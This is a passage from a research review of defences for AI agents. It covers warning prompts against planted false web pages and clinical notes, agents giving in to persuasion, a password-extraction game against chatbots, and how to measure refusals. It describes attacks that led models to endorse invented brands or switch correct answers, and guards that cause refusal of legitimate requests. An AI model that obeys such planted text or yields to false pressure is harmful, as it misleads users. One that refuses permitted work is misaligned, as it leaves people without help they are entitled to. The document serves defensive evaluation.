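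The test probably misses some useful checking. A search for a brand's safety inspections that finds none does not count, even though one would expect an invented brand to have no independent record.

With the warning, agents passed the test 17.1% to 17.2% of the time at all three levels, but the fooled rate still rose by about ten points from L1 to L3. A drop in checking therefore doesn't explain why the better-corroborated pages fooled more agents. Bi and colleagues suggest that when several pages appeared to support the false recommendation, checking was less likely to overturn it.

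There is very little direct evidence on whether the warning makes agents more likely to recover, which means accepting a false claim, checking it and then leaving the brand out of the final recommendations. With the warning, only 11 runs at L1, 9 at L2 and 3 at L3 accepted a claim and then checked it. Of these, 9, 6 and 2 recovered (82%, 67% and 67%). One different outcome at L3 would have changed its rate to 33% or 100%. The standard prompt produced only two eligible runs at each level, too few for a useful comparison.

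The 17 recoveries also account for very little of the warning's benefit, because the warning prevented more than 200 endorsements across the ten agents and three levels. Most agents that resisted must have distrusted the brand from the start, checked before accepting it, or dropped it without a check that met the strict test. Some recoveries may have been missed, because an agent's early acceptance is visible only if it writes something between searches. GPT-5.6 Sol's records contain no such text.

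Even the recorded recoveries may include mistakes. In an archived example from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is not one of the ten agents, the model criticised a web page for repeatedly recommending an invented power-bank brand. The program misclassified the criticism as an endorsement and labelled the run a recovery. Bi and colleagues point out this error, but a few more like it would matter among 23 cases.

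The researchers compared Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, searching freely, with versions of the same models that made one search, received the full pages and had to answer at once. Searching freely reduced endorsements under both prompts, including on questions where both versions encountered the false pages. It did little to help the agents recognize why the evidence was unreliable.

With the warning in place, switching on the reasoning mode also lowered the fooled rate, from 30.1% to 21.3% for Kimi-K3 and from 43.3% to 23.5% for Qwen3.8-27B. Extra reasoning hardly raised refusal accuracy in *RefusalBench*, but there the model could not search again when it was unsure.

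Other studies of warnings also found partial protection. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave research agents false documents and measured how often the final reports endorsed the false conclusion. They then added a prompt telling the agent to treat retrieved information as unverified until it found corroboration. On one system, DeerFlow, the rate fell from between 60% and 76% to between 37% and 57%, depending on the model. Adding another agent to check the finished report didn't always help. With the model Intern-S1-Pro, the rate was 62% when the prompt and the final check were combined, higher than with either alone, perhaps because the checking agent searched the same pool of documents and found the false ones again.

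Five models with search tools had each already classified every false document as misleading, but the research agents still adopted many of the documents' conclusions. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), models also acted on false notices that they explicitly distrusted, and forewarning gave partial protection. *SafeSearch* (2025) tested search agents on 300 generated cases and found that reminders in the prompt gave only limited protection.

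### Less useful, or more inclined to refuse?

Like other attack success rates, the fooled rate does not distinguish a good recommendation from no recommendation. Bi and colleagues warn in their appendix that a model can improve its risk handling by refusing broadly while becoming less useful, so they report usefulness separately. GPT-5.5 scored usefulness in a separate request that did not identify the invented brands.

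When the warning was added, usefulness under attack fell for all ten agents, by 0.01 to 0.27 points. On the clean collection, average usefulness stayed at 1.42, with some agents improving slightly and others getting slightly worse. The unchanged average is some evidence that the warning, unlike GRAB-RAG's refusal instruction, did not make the agents refuse more in general.

However, the scores only partly separate refusal from other losses of quality. An answer that essentially abandons the task scores 0, a partly useful one scores 1 and a fully useful one scores 2. Claude Opus 4.8's average of 1.42 with the warning could mean that 29% of its answers scored 0 and the rest scored 2, or that 58% scored 1 and none scored 0. Bi and colleagues publish no refusal rate that would show how often the model refused. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts refusals caused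 by contradictory false documents separately from cases where the agent accepts a false document as evidence.

Another of the six scales measures whether an answer's confidence matches the evidence. An answer scores 0 if it rejects every unknown brand indiscriminately. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 1.98 with the warning, so at most 1% of its answers can have been indiscriminate rejections. But an answer gets full marks for withholding a recommendation when the agent can't verify a claim, so well-reasoned abstention could have been common.

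The usefulness scale also has a flaw. Under the standard prompt, average usefulness was higher on the attacked collections (1.75) than on the clean one (1.42), even though the attacks added false pages. GPT-5.5 likely gave agents credit for recommending invented brands based on the retrieved pages, because it failed to identify the brands as invented. The warning lowered average usefulness under attack to 1.60, but some of that drop may come from agents no longer giving bad advice.

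The scale also treats every answer as a recommendation, although half the questions were requests for verification. An agent that correctly replies that it found no reliable evidence for a brand may lose points for not suggesting an alternative.

### The cost of extra searching

A warning that leads to more checking increases the computing needed to produce each answer. In HAE-GEO, agents given the warning searched or opened pages 1.82 more times per question on average and used 24.5% more tokens. The increase in searches and page openings ranged from 0.70 per question for GLM-4.7-Flash to 3.29 for MiniMax-M3.

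The agents that used the most extra tokens were not the ones that improved the most. Judging by counts inferred from the percentages, Kimi-K3 used about 2.6 million extra tokens over its 360 attacked runs and made 33 fewer endorsements, or roughly 77,000 tokens per endorsement avoided. GPT-5.6 Sol used about 2.9 million extra tokens and made only one or two fewer endorsements, if the fixed rules counted its answers correctly.

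These averages cover only the attacked collections, but where attacks are rare, ordinary questions account for most of the cost. A score based on λ leaves this cost out, so a developer would have to add it separately.

### Defences other than warnings

Zhang and colleagues did not test a warning prompt in their study of research agents. They examined three other kinds of defence and concluded that none stopped the attack without making the output worse.

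The simplest approach was to block eight platforms with user-generated content, including Reddit and Wikipedia, from Co-STORM's search results. Co-STORM did not search more to compensate, and the average number of sources per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. A model scored the reports from 1 to 5, and the average score fell very slightly, from 4.30 without blocking to 4.26 with it.

Zhang and colleagues argue that such scores mostly reflect how well the model writes and could miss the loss of forum users' first-hand experience. That is plausible, since someone asking how to cancel a subscription may learn more from other customers than from the company. But their measurements don't show that the loss is large.

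Screening retrieved text before the agent uses it would preserve honest posts, but it would require more model calls. Having a model judge each item of user-generated content would add 7% to 11%, and judging every source would add 33% to 61%. Statistical detectors that need less computation did only a little better than chance.

Checking the finished report worked no better. The researchers compared attacked and clean reports on the same question and found them very similar, because the false recommendation changed only a small part of the text, so a filter that looks for unusual reports would miss the attacked ones. Blocking whole platforms remains the most reliable of the three defences, but it can't stop a false page on an unblocked site.

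## What do guarded prompts do when a speaker applies the pressure?

Unlike a web page, a person talking to an agent can read its answer and argue with it. A guard that helps the agent resist the self-declared historian who insists the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899 also affects how it responds to other people. Suppose the agent trusted the forged document and answered 1899, and a second user points out that the tower's own website gives 1889. The agent should change its answer, but a prompt that tells it to resist pressure may lead it to keep the wrong one.

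### The two costs of a guard

In a dialogue, a guard can make the agent refuse to answer or reject a true correction. The table uses the error penalty λ to score each response to a challenge.

| Response to the challenge | Agent was right, challenge is false | Agent was wrong, challenge is true |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its answer | 1 | −λ |
| Accepts the speaker's answer | −λ | 1 |
| Refuses | 0 | 0 |

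Suppose a guard makes the agent keep answers it would otherwise have given up. The agent gains 1 + λ for each false challenge it now resists and loses 1 + λ for each true correction it now rejects. The guard is therefore worth having if it leads the agent to resist more false challenges than it rejects true corrections, regardless of the size of λ.

In a hypothetical example, an unguarded agent gives in to 80% of challenges, whether the challenge is right or wrong, and a guard halves this to 40%. If 80 of 100 challenges are wrong, the guard saves 32 correct answers and blocks 8 corrections, a net gain of 24 correct answers. If only 20 are wrong, the same guard causes a net loss of 24. The second case is plausible when users are more reliable on the subject than the agent is.

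If the guard makes the agent refuse instead, it gains λ for each false challenge and loses 1 for each true correction. In the second case, it would prevent 8 errors but lose 32 corrections, so it would be worth having only if λ were above 4.

### Repetition, authority and consensus

Repetition works partly by making the message longer. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had Hunyuan-7B argue for wrong answers to exam questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly. Hunyuan-7B writes out its reasoning before its argument, and the researchers sent Qwen2.5-7B the argument with that reasoning intact, removed or replaced.

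| Text sent with the argument | Qwen adopted the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| Hunyuan's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random word fragments of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

Meaningless padding was nearly as persuasive as real reasoning, and repeating the conclusion was more persuasive than either. But the number of repetitions mattered little when the researchers fixed the total length at 362 tokens. Stating the conclusion once amid padding persuaded Qwen about 73% of the time, and stating it ten times did no better. With padding alone, the rate rose from 47.0% at 20 tokens to 67.8% at 1,000. Content still had some effect, since arguments were less persuasive when they included reasoning from another model, which could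 conflict with them.

A speaker can also repeat a claim over several turns. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, sent six models up to four messages in favour of a false answer. The first message asserted the answer, and in most conversations arguments followed. The smallest model, Llama 3.2-3B, made 82.5% of its changes right after the first message, before any arguments. GPT-4o-mini made only 19.4% of its changes then, so a single-message test would have missed most of its failures.

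Claimed status had no consistent effect. On general-knowledge questions, when the speaker was presented as a supervisor, the share of correct answers that Llama 3.3-70B kept fell from 45.3% to 31.6%, but Mistral 7B's share rose from 8.9% to 27.4%. Describing the speaker as "one of us" hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's share, which went from 84.0% to 85.9%.

A claimed expert consensus can change a model's decisions more often than a single claimed expert can. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, added notes to patient records and gave the records to MDAgents, a system that assigns each medical case to one model or to a team of models that discuss it. When MDAgents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a note reporting expert consensus for a wrong option changed 38.3% of its correct decisions to that option, while a note from a self-described specialist changed only 6.2%. The notes also differ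 in wording, which may explain part of the gap.

Discussion among the agents offered little protection, because they all read the same note. With Llama 3.3-70B, most agents in a team agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of records without an attack, and in almost two thirds when the note falsely reported agreement among doctors.

### An instruction to keep correct answers

Huang and colleagues used 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, biomedical research and hate speech, keeping only those that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence. GPT-4o also wrote the false arguments. The messages relied on repetition, logic, credibility or emotion. Six further strategies involved changing the speaker's claimed status, making the wording more polite, adding statistics, or telling the model it had a trait such as low self-esteem.

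After each message, the researchers asked the original question again but kept this check out of the conversation. They define robustness as the share of initially correct answers that are still correct after four messages. With no further strategy, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.0% on general facts but 42.9% on biomedical questions, where the six models were also least robust on average. Larger models were not reliably more robust. Qwen 2.5-7B averaged 49.3%, while the 72-billion-parameter version averaged 32.5%.

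The researchers then added a system prompt telling the model to "maintain correct answers even when presented with persuasive arguments". They seem to have tested this prompt on questions where the model had already given in at least once, so the scores are probably lower than they would be on a new sample of questions. The last two columns come from conversations in which the model also had to state its confidence.

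| Model | No instruction | With instruction | Confidence requested, no instruction | Confidence requested, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 46.0% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 11.4% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 15.6% | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 27.2% | 71.1% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 19.4% | 20.5% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 21.6% | 40.4% |

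Without the request for confidence, the instruction raised the average for all six models, though by less than three points for Qwen 2.5-7B. The exact gains are uncertain because breakdowns in the paper's appendix conflict. For Mistral 7B on general facts, one implies a rise from about 56% to 67%, and another gives 21% to 80%.

The models had to answer yes or no, so none of the gain comes from refusals, but it may still come from models keeping their answers whether or not they are correct. A model can't identify which of its answers are correct, so the simplest way to follow the instruction is to keep them all. Huang and colleagues challenged only correct answers, so a model that never changed an answer would score 100%.

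### Asking for confidence

Repeatedly stating an attitude can strengthen people's resistance to persuasion. Huang and colleagues tried something similar with the models by asking them to rate their confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer, but average robustness fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and domain.

The effect varied widely. On general facts, GPT-4o-mini's robustness barely changed when the speaker used no further strategy (84.0% to 82.9%), but it fell from 82.5% to 40.2% when the speaker claimed authority. Qwen 2.5-7B's robustness fell from 61.1% to 4.9% on hate speech, while Mistral 7B's rose from 8.9% to 45.2% on general facts. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking for a number may bring out hidden doubts, or that the extra task may interfere with keeping an answer, but they tested neither explanation.

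These results are a problem for a guard that tells an agent to refuse whenever its confidence is low. The request itself can change the answer, and the stated confidence may not identify which answers are likely to change. For GPT-4o-mini, answers that stayed the same through all the messages had an average starting confidence of 4.56, compared with 4.20 for those that changed after the first message. For Qwen 2.5-7B, the averages were 2.85 and 4.01, so a confidence threshold would tend to withhold the answers that the model was most likely to keep.

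### A prompt that looks for weak arguments

Zhao and colleagues wrote a guard that makes the model examine the other speaker's argument instead of telling it to stand firm. Before answering, the model must identify misleading, incorrect or irrelevant statements in the speaker's message and explain why they should not affect its reasoning. It must then rely on the question, the facts and its own knowledge. In the tests, Llama-3-8B generated arguments for wrong answers, and the guard reduced how often several models adopted those answers.

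The paper divides responses into those that adopt the speaker's answer, those that keep the original answer, and all others. The third group includes both refusals and other wrong answers, so a fall in persuasion alone could mean that the models had stopped answering. But in this experiment, the models also kept their original answers more often. Since those answers were all correct, at least part of the improvement came from resisting false arguments.

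It is less clear that the warning caused the improvement, because the guarded prompt also asks the model to reason first, while the ordinary prompt demands a single letter and forbids any explanation. Reasoning by itself helps models resist persuasion. In the same paper, turning on a model's reasoning mode reduced successful persuasion by 3.4 percentage points on average when the persuader's reasoning was hidden, and by 10.4 points when it was visible. A fairer comparison would let the model reason under both prompts and add the warning to only one.

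The correct answer was always A and the wrong one always D, so a model biased toward A would appear resistant to the pressure. Swapping the two letters changed the rates but not the pattern across models.

The prompt also assumes the speaker is wrong. It tells the model to find faults and explain why they shouldn't matter, and a model can find faults in almost any message. If the second user in the Eiffel Tower case gives the right year but misremembers the website's name, the agent may use that mistake as a reason to keep answering 1899. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt can "suppress useful belief updating", but they challenged only correct answers and so could not measure the effect.

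### False arguments and true corrections together

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) introduces DuET-PD, which tests persuasion in both directions. It has 2,246 multiple-choice questions, 1,300 on professional knowledge and 946 on safety. The speaker argues for a plausible wrong option if the model's first answer is right, and for the right option if that answer is wrong.

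Both kinds of speaker use the same seven techniques, including repetition, evidence, expert endorsement and appeals to emotion. Each message opens by stating what the correct answer "actually" is. The conversation lasts three turns, with a hidden check after each. The table gives results for some of the models on the knowledge questions. The last column is the difference between the two acceptance rates.

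| Model | Right at first | Accepted true corrections | Accepted false arguments | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.9% | 85.3% | 51.1% | 34.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.1% | 96.4% | 71.3% | 25.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 40.0% | 85.0% | 67.8% | 17.2 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 24.2% | 88.0% | 73.3% | 14.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.4% | 98.7% | 96.7% | 2.1 |

Llama-3.1-8B accepted nearly everything, true or false, so it would look like the best of the five models on a test with only true corrections and the worst on a test with only false arguments. GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B accepted false arguments at similar rates, but GPT-4o-mini accepted more true corrections, so it was better at distinguishing true from false.

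A guard that improves a model's judgement makes it accept fewer false arguments while still accepting true corrections at a high rate, whereas a guard that only makes the model more stubborn makes it accept fewer of both.

The difference between the rates is still an imperfect measure of judgement, because the true and false messages concern different questions. A model could produce a positive difference without examining the speaker's argument if it is surer of its correct answers and so holds on to them more firmly. This tendency is useful, but it would fail against a false argument when the model is right but unsure.

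Tan and colleagues tried a guard that tells Llama-3.1-8B to be "cautious and critical", to accept correct information and to avoid being swayed by information that may be incorrect. This is more balanced than an instruction to stand firm, but it doesn't explain how to recognise correct information, which this model seemed unable to do.

They compared the prompt with training based on pairs of better and worse responses. One version rewarded only resistance to false arguments, while a "holistic" version also rewarded acceptance of true ones. Only the holistic training improved both. On the safety questions, it raised the model's accuracy after false persuasion from 4.21% to 76.54%. Results from one small model are limited evidence about balanced prompts, and a model that already distinguishes true from false arguments fairly well might benefit more from one.

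### A true note written like the false one

The medical experiments by Sakib and colleagues provide a cleaner control. The pressure comes from a note in the patient's record rather than a live user, but many of the notes use the same devices, such as claims of expertise and consensus. The main test uses 591 medical licensing exam questions and eight attacks, six that try to persuade the model and two that give it an instruction.

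One of the defences is an ordinary guarded prompt, which warns that the record may contain text meant to change the model's instructions. Attack success here is the share of initially correct answers that switch to the attacker's option. MedAgents is a second multi-model system, in which specialist models discuss a case until they agree.

| System | Attack success, no warning | Attack success, warning | Clean accuracy, no warning | Clean accuracy, warning |
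|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 28.7% | 20.1% | 90.9% | 91.5% |
| MDAgents with Qwen | 26.8% | 18.7% | 89.3% | 90.5% |
| MedAgents with Qwen | 21.7% | 11.4% | 90.4% | 90.5% |
| Llama alone | 52.2% | 51.0% | 83.2% | 83.6% |
| MDAgents with Llama | 60.9% | 61.1% | 81.4% | 78.8% |

The warning helped Qwen with no apparent downside but barely helped Llama. It made Llama slightly worse against the note reporting expert consensus, with attack success rising from 44.9% to 47.6% for the model on its own. That note gives no instruction, so a warning about changed instructions hardly applies to it.

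Qwen's clean accuracy suggests that the warning had no harmful side effects on the clean records, but these contain no added notes, so they can't show whether the warning makes Qwen ignore useful ones. A system that deleted every added note without reading it would have zero attack success and unchanged clean accuracy, even though it would discard every useful message from a colleague.

Sakib and colleagues therefore added a true note. On the exam questions, this is the expert-consensus note with the attacker's option replaced by the correct one. The style, claimed source and position in the record are the same, so a system can't tell the two notes apart by tone or appeal to experts and has to judge which recommendation suits the patient.

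They used this control on their own defence. In that defence, a small model first separates the patient's findings from clinical judgements such as diagnoses and recommendations. If any of the judgements supports the system's decision, a larger model checks each judgement against the findings and its own medical knowledge. The system then decides again without the judgements that failed. The defence lowered attack success to between 3.7% and 7.4%, far below the rate with the warning, and changed clean accuracy by less than half a point.

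The true note showed a drawback that did not appear in clean accuracy. The last column is the share of the note's benefit that remained after the check.

| System | No note | True note, no defence | True note, defence | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 90.9% | 98.3% | 92.7% | 24% |
| MDAgents with Qwen | 89.3% | 98.1% | 92.6% | 38% |
| MedAgents with Qwen | 90.4% | 96.8% | 92.9% | 39% |
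| Llama alone | 83.2% | 95.9% | 89.7% | 51% |
| MDAgents with Llama | 81.4% | 96.3% | 89.7% | 56% |

The defence did more than delete notes, because it preserved some of the benefit, but in three of the five systems it lost well over half. The losses were mostly on questions where the system needed help. Of the true notes whose removal led to a wrong answer, 92% concerned questions that the system also got wrong without the note. The checking model approves a recommendation only if it can confirm it, and a model that could confirm the answer would often have found it without help.

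This problem was worse on harder questions. On a set of difficult medical questions, MDAgents with Qwen scored 37% with no note, 83% with a true note, and 52% when the defence was applied to a true note. With a simpler check, in which one model read the whole record and listed unsupported sentences, Qwen scored 34% on 50 of these questions with a true note, compared with 52% for the full defence.

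Loosening the defence made it reject fewer true notes, but also fewer false ones. When the researchers let the larger model check each note against the whole record, including the note itself, accuracy with a true note rose from 92% to 99% for Qwen alone on 100 exam questions. Average success for two of the attacks also rose, from 12% to 23%.

Sakib and colleagues did not run the true note with the warning prompt, so the published figures can't show whether Qwen's good results with the warning came from better judgement or from giving less weight to all notes.

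### When the speaker pushes for an answer that doesn't exist

In the experiments above, the agent had to keep or adopt a correct answer, but a speaker can also press for an answer when there is none to give. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (August 2026) uses a transcript with no usable information, so the right response is to abstain. Prompts that encouraged cooperation lowered Llama-8B's abstention rate from 91% to 58%. The model's high abstention rate without pressure was therefore a poor guide to its behavior when a speaker wanted help.

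The study covers several kinds of pressure, each in three wordings. GPT-5.2's abstention rate fell to 0.18 under one wording, but the other wordings of the same pressure did not produce a similar drop. This suggests that the model was reacting to a particular phrase. A researcher who tested only that wording would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was highly vulnerable to that kind of pressure, so tests of guarded prompts also need several wordings.

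An abstention rate doesn't measure how bad the remaining responses are. One model may give a guess with a warning that the transcript is unclear, while another gives a detailed, invented summary as fact. Strictly speaking, neither has abstained. A guard that turned confident inventions into hedged guesses would make the agent safer without necessarily changing its abstention rate, so a study should count these two kinds of response separately.

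Users can also disguise questions that an agent should refuse. In *OffTopicEval* (2025), these are questions outside the agent's limited job. Grounding prompts, which direct the model back to its assigned task, raised the refusal rate by up to 41 percentage points. This large gain from a prompt alone fits the evidence from missing documents, because the agent can compare the request with its job description without knowing any outside facts.

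That figure counts only questions the agent should refuse. A booking assistant that refused every unusually worded request would also score well on disguised questions, but it would fail a traveller who explained a long family situation before asking to change a ticket. The matching control is a set of legitimate questions with similarly elaborate wording. Plain, short questions would be too easy, since an agent could refuse anything that looks like a disguise and still answer all of them.

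## How can a study show that the guard caused the change?

A guard caused a change only if the same agent would have responded differently to the same question without it. Several of the experiments described so far can't establish this, because they changed other things along with the guard. The prompt that told models to look for weak arguments also let them reason before answering, and the context-faithful instruction in *MisleadQA* changed several requirements at once. A fairly small study can separate such causes if it is designed to do so from the start.

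### A small study, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to test a guard on an agent that answers from five retrieved documents. The developer starts with a base prompt and adds three neutral sentences, such as "Write in plain English". For each guard level, the developer then replaces one neutral sentence with a guard clause.

| Level | First added sentence | Second added sentence | Third added sentence |
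|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| Mild | "Some documents may contain false statements." | Neutral | Neutral |
| Medium | Same warning | "Compare the documents before you answer." | Neutral |
| Strict | Same warning | Same instruction | "If they disagree, say that you cannot answer." |

All four prompts are about the same length, so added length can't explain a change in the answers. Length can matter by itself, as when meaningless padding persuaded Qwen2.5-7B almost as well as real reasoning did. Neighbouring levels differ by one clause, so comparing them shows which clause made the difference. If refusals jump only at the strict level, the warning did not cause them on its own. A clause's effect may still depend on the clauses before it, and testing that would require all eight combinations of the three clauses.

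The developer then asks the same 200 questions under pressure and in a clean condition. Under pressure, one of the five documents the agent reads is a forgery. In the clean condition, a harmless document replaces the forgery, so the agent still reads five.

Using the same questions at every level rules out the possibility that one level got easier ones. It also makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose the agent answers b = 30 questions correctly only with the warning and c = 10 correctly only without it. With n = 200 questions, accuracy rises by 10 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much the result would typically vary by chance, is

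√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

or about 3.1 points. If each level had its own 200 questions and the accuracies were 50% and 60%, the standard error would be about 4.9 points.

The clean condition shows how much of the change has nothing to do with the attack. Suppose the refusal rates are as follows:

| Condition | Neutral prompt | Strict guard | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 24% | 20 points |
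| Under pressure | 10% | 60% | 50 points |

The guard raised refusals by 50 points under pressure and by 20 points without an attack, so only the remaining 30 points are a response to the forged document. Even that response doesn't prove that the agent recognised a forgery, because a true document that contradicted the others might have had the same effect. A study could test this by using a true document in the same style as the forgery, like the true note in the medical experiments.

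Each clause also needs to be tested in several wordings, because one phrase can have an odd effect, as with the single wording that lowered GPT-5.2's abstention rate. If three wordings of the strict guard produce refusal rates of 30%, 45% and 62%, and three of the medium guard produce 22%, 35% and 48%, a study that tests one wording of each could easily rank the two guards in the wrong order.

Repeated runs are necessary because most models choose their words partly at random. Running the neutral prompt three times shows how often outcomes change when the prompt stays the same, and a guard has to change them more often than that. Three runs of 200 questions are still evidence about only 200 questions, so treating them as 600 would make the results look too certain. With four levels, three wordings, two conditions, 200 questions and three runs, the study needs 14,400 responses.

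The developer should mix the guard levels together and run them over the same period, because a model on a provider's servers can change from one week to the next. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested security agents on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9.4% of them in one run and 87.2% in a later run, after the researchers' account had passed an OpenAI verification scheme. On a second benchmark, which tests the investigation of past attacks, its score fell from 91.4% to 78.8%. The paper doesn't attribute these changes to the verification alone, since the dates and possibly the provider's systems also differed. A developer who had tested the neutral prompt in the first run and a guarded prompt in the second would have credited the guard with a gain of about 78 points on Cybench.

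### Checking the order of the guard levels

The word "strict" describes what the prompt's author intended, and a model may refuse less often under a prompt meant to be stricter. The developer should check the order of strictness by measuring refusal rates on separate questions before the main study. If the main study's own refusal rates decided which guard was stricter, the finding that stricter guards lead to more refusals would be true by definition.

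*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) tested an ordered set of defences on both attackers and ordinary users. The attackers were 15,448 players of an online game, who submitted about 280,000 prompts over five weeks to try to make a model reveal a password. The researchers randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models and gave the model one of three tasks, also chosen at random. They also randomised the order of the game's three middle levels. To represent ordinary users, they took 1,000 prompts from a public chat dataset and wrote 60 borderline ones, such as a request for good ways to protect a password. The table gives the results for GPT-4 as a general chatbot.

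| Level | Defence | Attackers who failed | Ordinary prompts refused | Borderline prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 11% | Baseline | Baseline |
| B | Short prompt | 20% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| C1 | Short prompt and word filter | 43% | 3.4% | 26.3% |
| C2 | Short prompt and checking model | 39% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| C3 | Long prompt | 93% | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| D | Long prompt, word filter and checking model | 78% | 1.9% | 26.3% |

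Level D contains everything in C3 and more, yet fewer attackers failed against it, probably because only the most skilled players beat all three C levels and reached D. Similarly, C2 looked weaker than B when the model was GPT-3.5 (15% against 21%), although C2 includes B's prompt. Randomising the order of the C levels made them comparable with one another, but not with the levels before and after them.

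A study with fixed documents avoids this problem, because every guard level faces the same attacks. But those attacks don't adapt. Pfister and colleagues argue that fixed attacks make defences look better than they are, since a real attacker who fails will try something else. Randomly assigning each attacker to a single guard level would keep the comparison fair and still allow the attacks to adapt.

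The defences also rank differently by their effect on ordinary users, which a single scale of strictness would hide. The word filter stopped fewer than half the attackers but refused a quarter of the borderline prompts, because it blocks any message that contains "password" or "secret". The long prompt stopped far more attackers and refused almost none of the borderline prompts. The borderline rates are rough, since 3.5% is just two prompts.

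It is hard to say why the long prompt did so well, because the experiment changed all its clauses together. The prompt forbids hints, translations and codes, gives examples of attacks, and includes an instruction to answer normal questions "without hesitation". That instruction may explain the low refusal rate. For the first three weeks, the prompt mistakenly contained a second, wrong password. The researchers believe this made no significant difference, but they did not investigate it.

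The long prompt also made the model's replies to harmless requests noticeably shorter, and the short prompt did so to a lesser extent. A study that counts only refusals in the clean condition would miss this change.

### Choosing the questions

Researchers often keep only the hard questions because easy ones rarely show any effect, but this changes the result. In *Jagged Judges*, which used five levels of pressure, selecting hard items raised measured susceptibility by between 5.3 and 12.7 percentage points. A susceptibility rate measured only on hard questions doesn't describe how the agent would behave on ordinary ones.

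Testing a guard only on questions the agent previously got wrong can also make a useless guard look effective. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of accepting a forged answer on any question in any run. The developer asks 1,000 questions with the neutral prompt, keeps the 300 or so on which the agent accepted the forgery, and tries the guard on those. Even if the guard does nothing, the acceptance rate will fall from 100% to about 30%, because chance determined which questions were kept. The fall would be smaller with real questions, because some are reliably hard. The developer can avoid this error by discarding the selection run and testing both the neutral prompt and the guard in fresh runs.

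### Recognising a refusal

The simplest detector looks for fixed phrases. Pfister and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it began with words such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not", or contained certain other phrases. A second method makes the agent fill in a form with a field for the answer and an option to abstain. The third asks another model to judge the reply. The methods disagree on quite ordinary replies about the Eiffel Tower:

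| Reply | Fixed phrases | Answer field | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry for the confusion, it opened in 1889." | Refusal | Answer | Probably an answer |
| "The sources conflict on the year." | Answer | Abstention, if the agent selects it | Probably a refusal |
| "Probably 1899, but I cannot be certain." | Answer | Answer, without the hedge | Depends on its instructions |
| Nothing | Answer | Missing value | Depends on its instructions |

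The first two rows are a particular problem for tests of guards. A warned agent is more likely to mention conflicting sources or correct an earlier statement, so the detector's error rate may change with the guard level.

Winninger (2026) calls measurement the main problem with the refusal study in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*. Searching replies for words such as "I" or "Sure" does not work, and changing a judge model's system prompt can change its score, though judge models can recognise partial refusals. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to sort replies into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, and checked 200 of its labels by hand.

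A judge can rank systems reasonably well and still score them too high or too low. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, compared its judge with three human experts. The judge ranked models' defences similarly but scored them 23.8 points higher on a 100-point scale. If such an error is constant, it cancels out when a developer compares two guard levels, but it doesn't cancel out if it depends on the style of the reply, because guards change style. People should therefore label a sample of replies from every guard level without knowing which level each reply came from.

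Empty replies need their own rule, because a model, a filter or a broken connection can produce them. *FUSE* reports both the share of queries that end without compliant content, including those with empty replies, and the rate of refusals that the model expressed in text. These can differ greatly, as the rate of silent drops by the provider's systems reached 78.6%. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, a study of filters, also count every empty reply as a refusal. That is reasonable if a filter usually causes them, but it would make the agent look cautious during a server failure. Kassianik and colleagues recorded six connection and server errors for another model, MiniMax M3, as failures instead of refusals.

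The two benchmarks in that study of security agents also treat refusals differently. The detector flags a refusal when a turn contains text, takes no action and matches a list of phrases, or when there is a signal that the provider's filter stepped in. Cybench counts a refused attempt as a failure. In the first run, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of its 117 attempts and, by calculation, solved the other 11, so its overall accuracy was 9.4% and its answered accuracy was 100%.

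On the investigation benchmark, Kassianik and colleagues flag an attempt if a refusal appears anywhere in its record, but they don't change its score. Claude Fable 5 refused at some point in 5 of 93 attempts and could still earn points in them by later answering correctly. The same attempt can therefore count as both a refusal and a correct answer, so the shares c, r and w may add up to more than 1. To compare guard levels, a study needs to give each attempt one final label and record refusals along the way separately.

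### How the answer format changes refusals

Asking questions in multiple-choice form can almost eliminate refusals. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, each in its original four-option form and in an open form without the options. Llama refused many of the open questions, and Qwen refused fewer. In the multiple-choice form, both models almost always chose a letter, even on questions that Llama had refused in at least six of ten open runs. They were about as likely to choose the right letter on those questions as on the ones they never refused.

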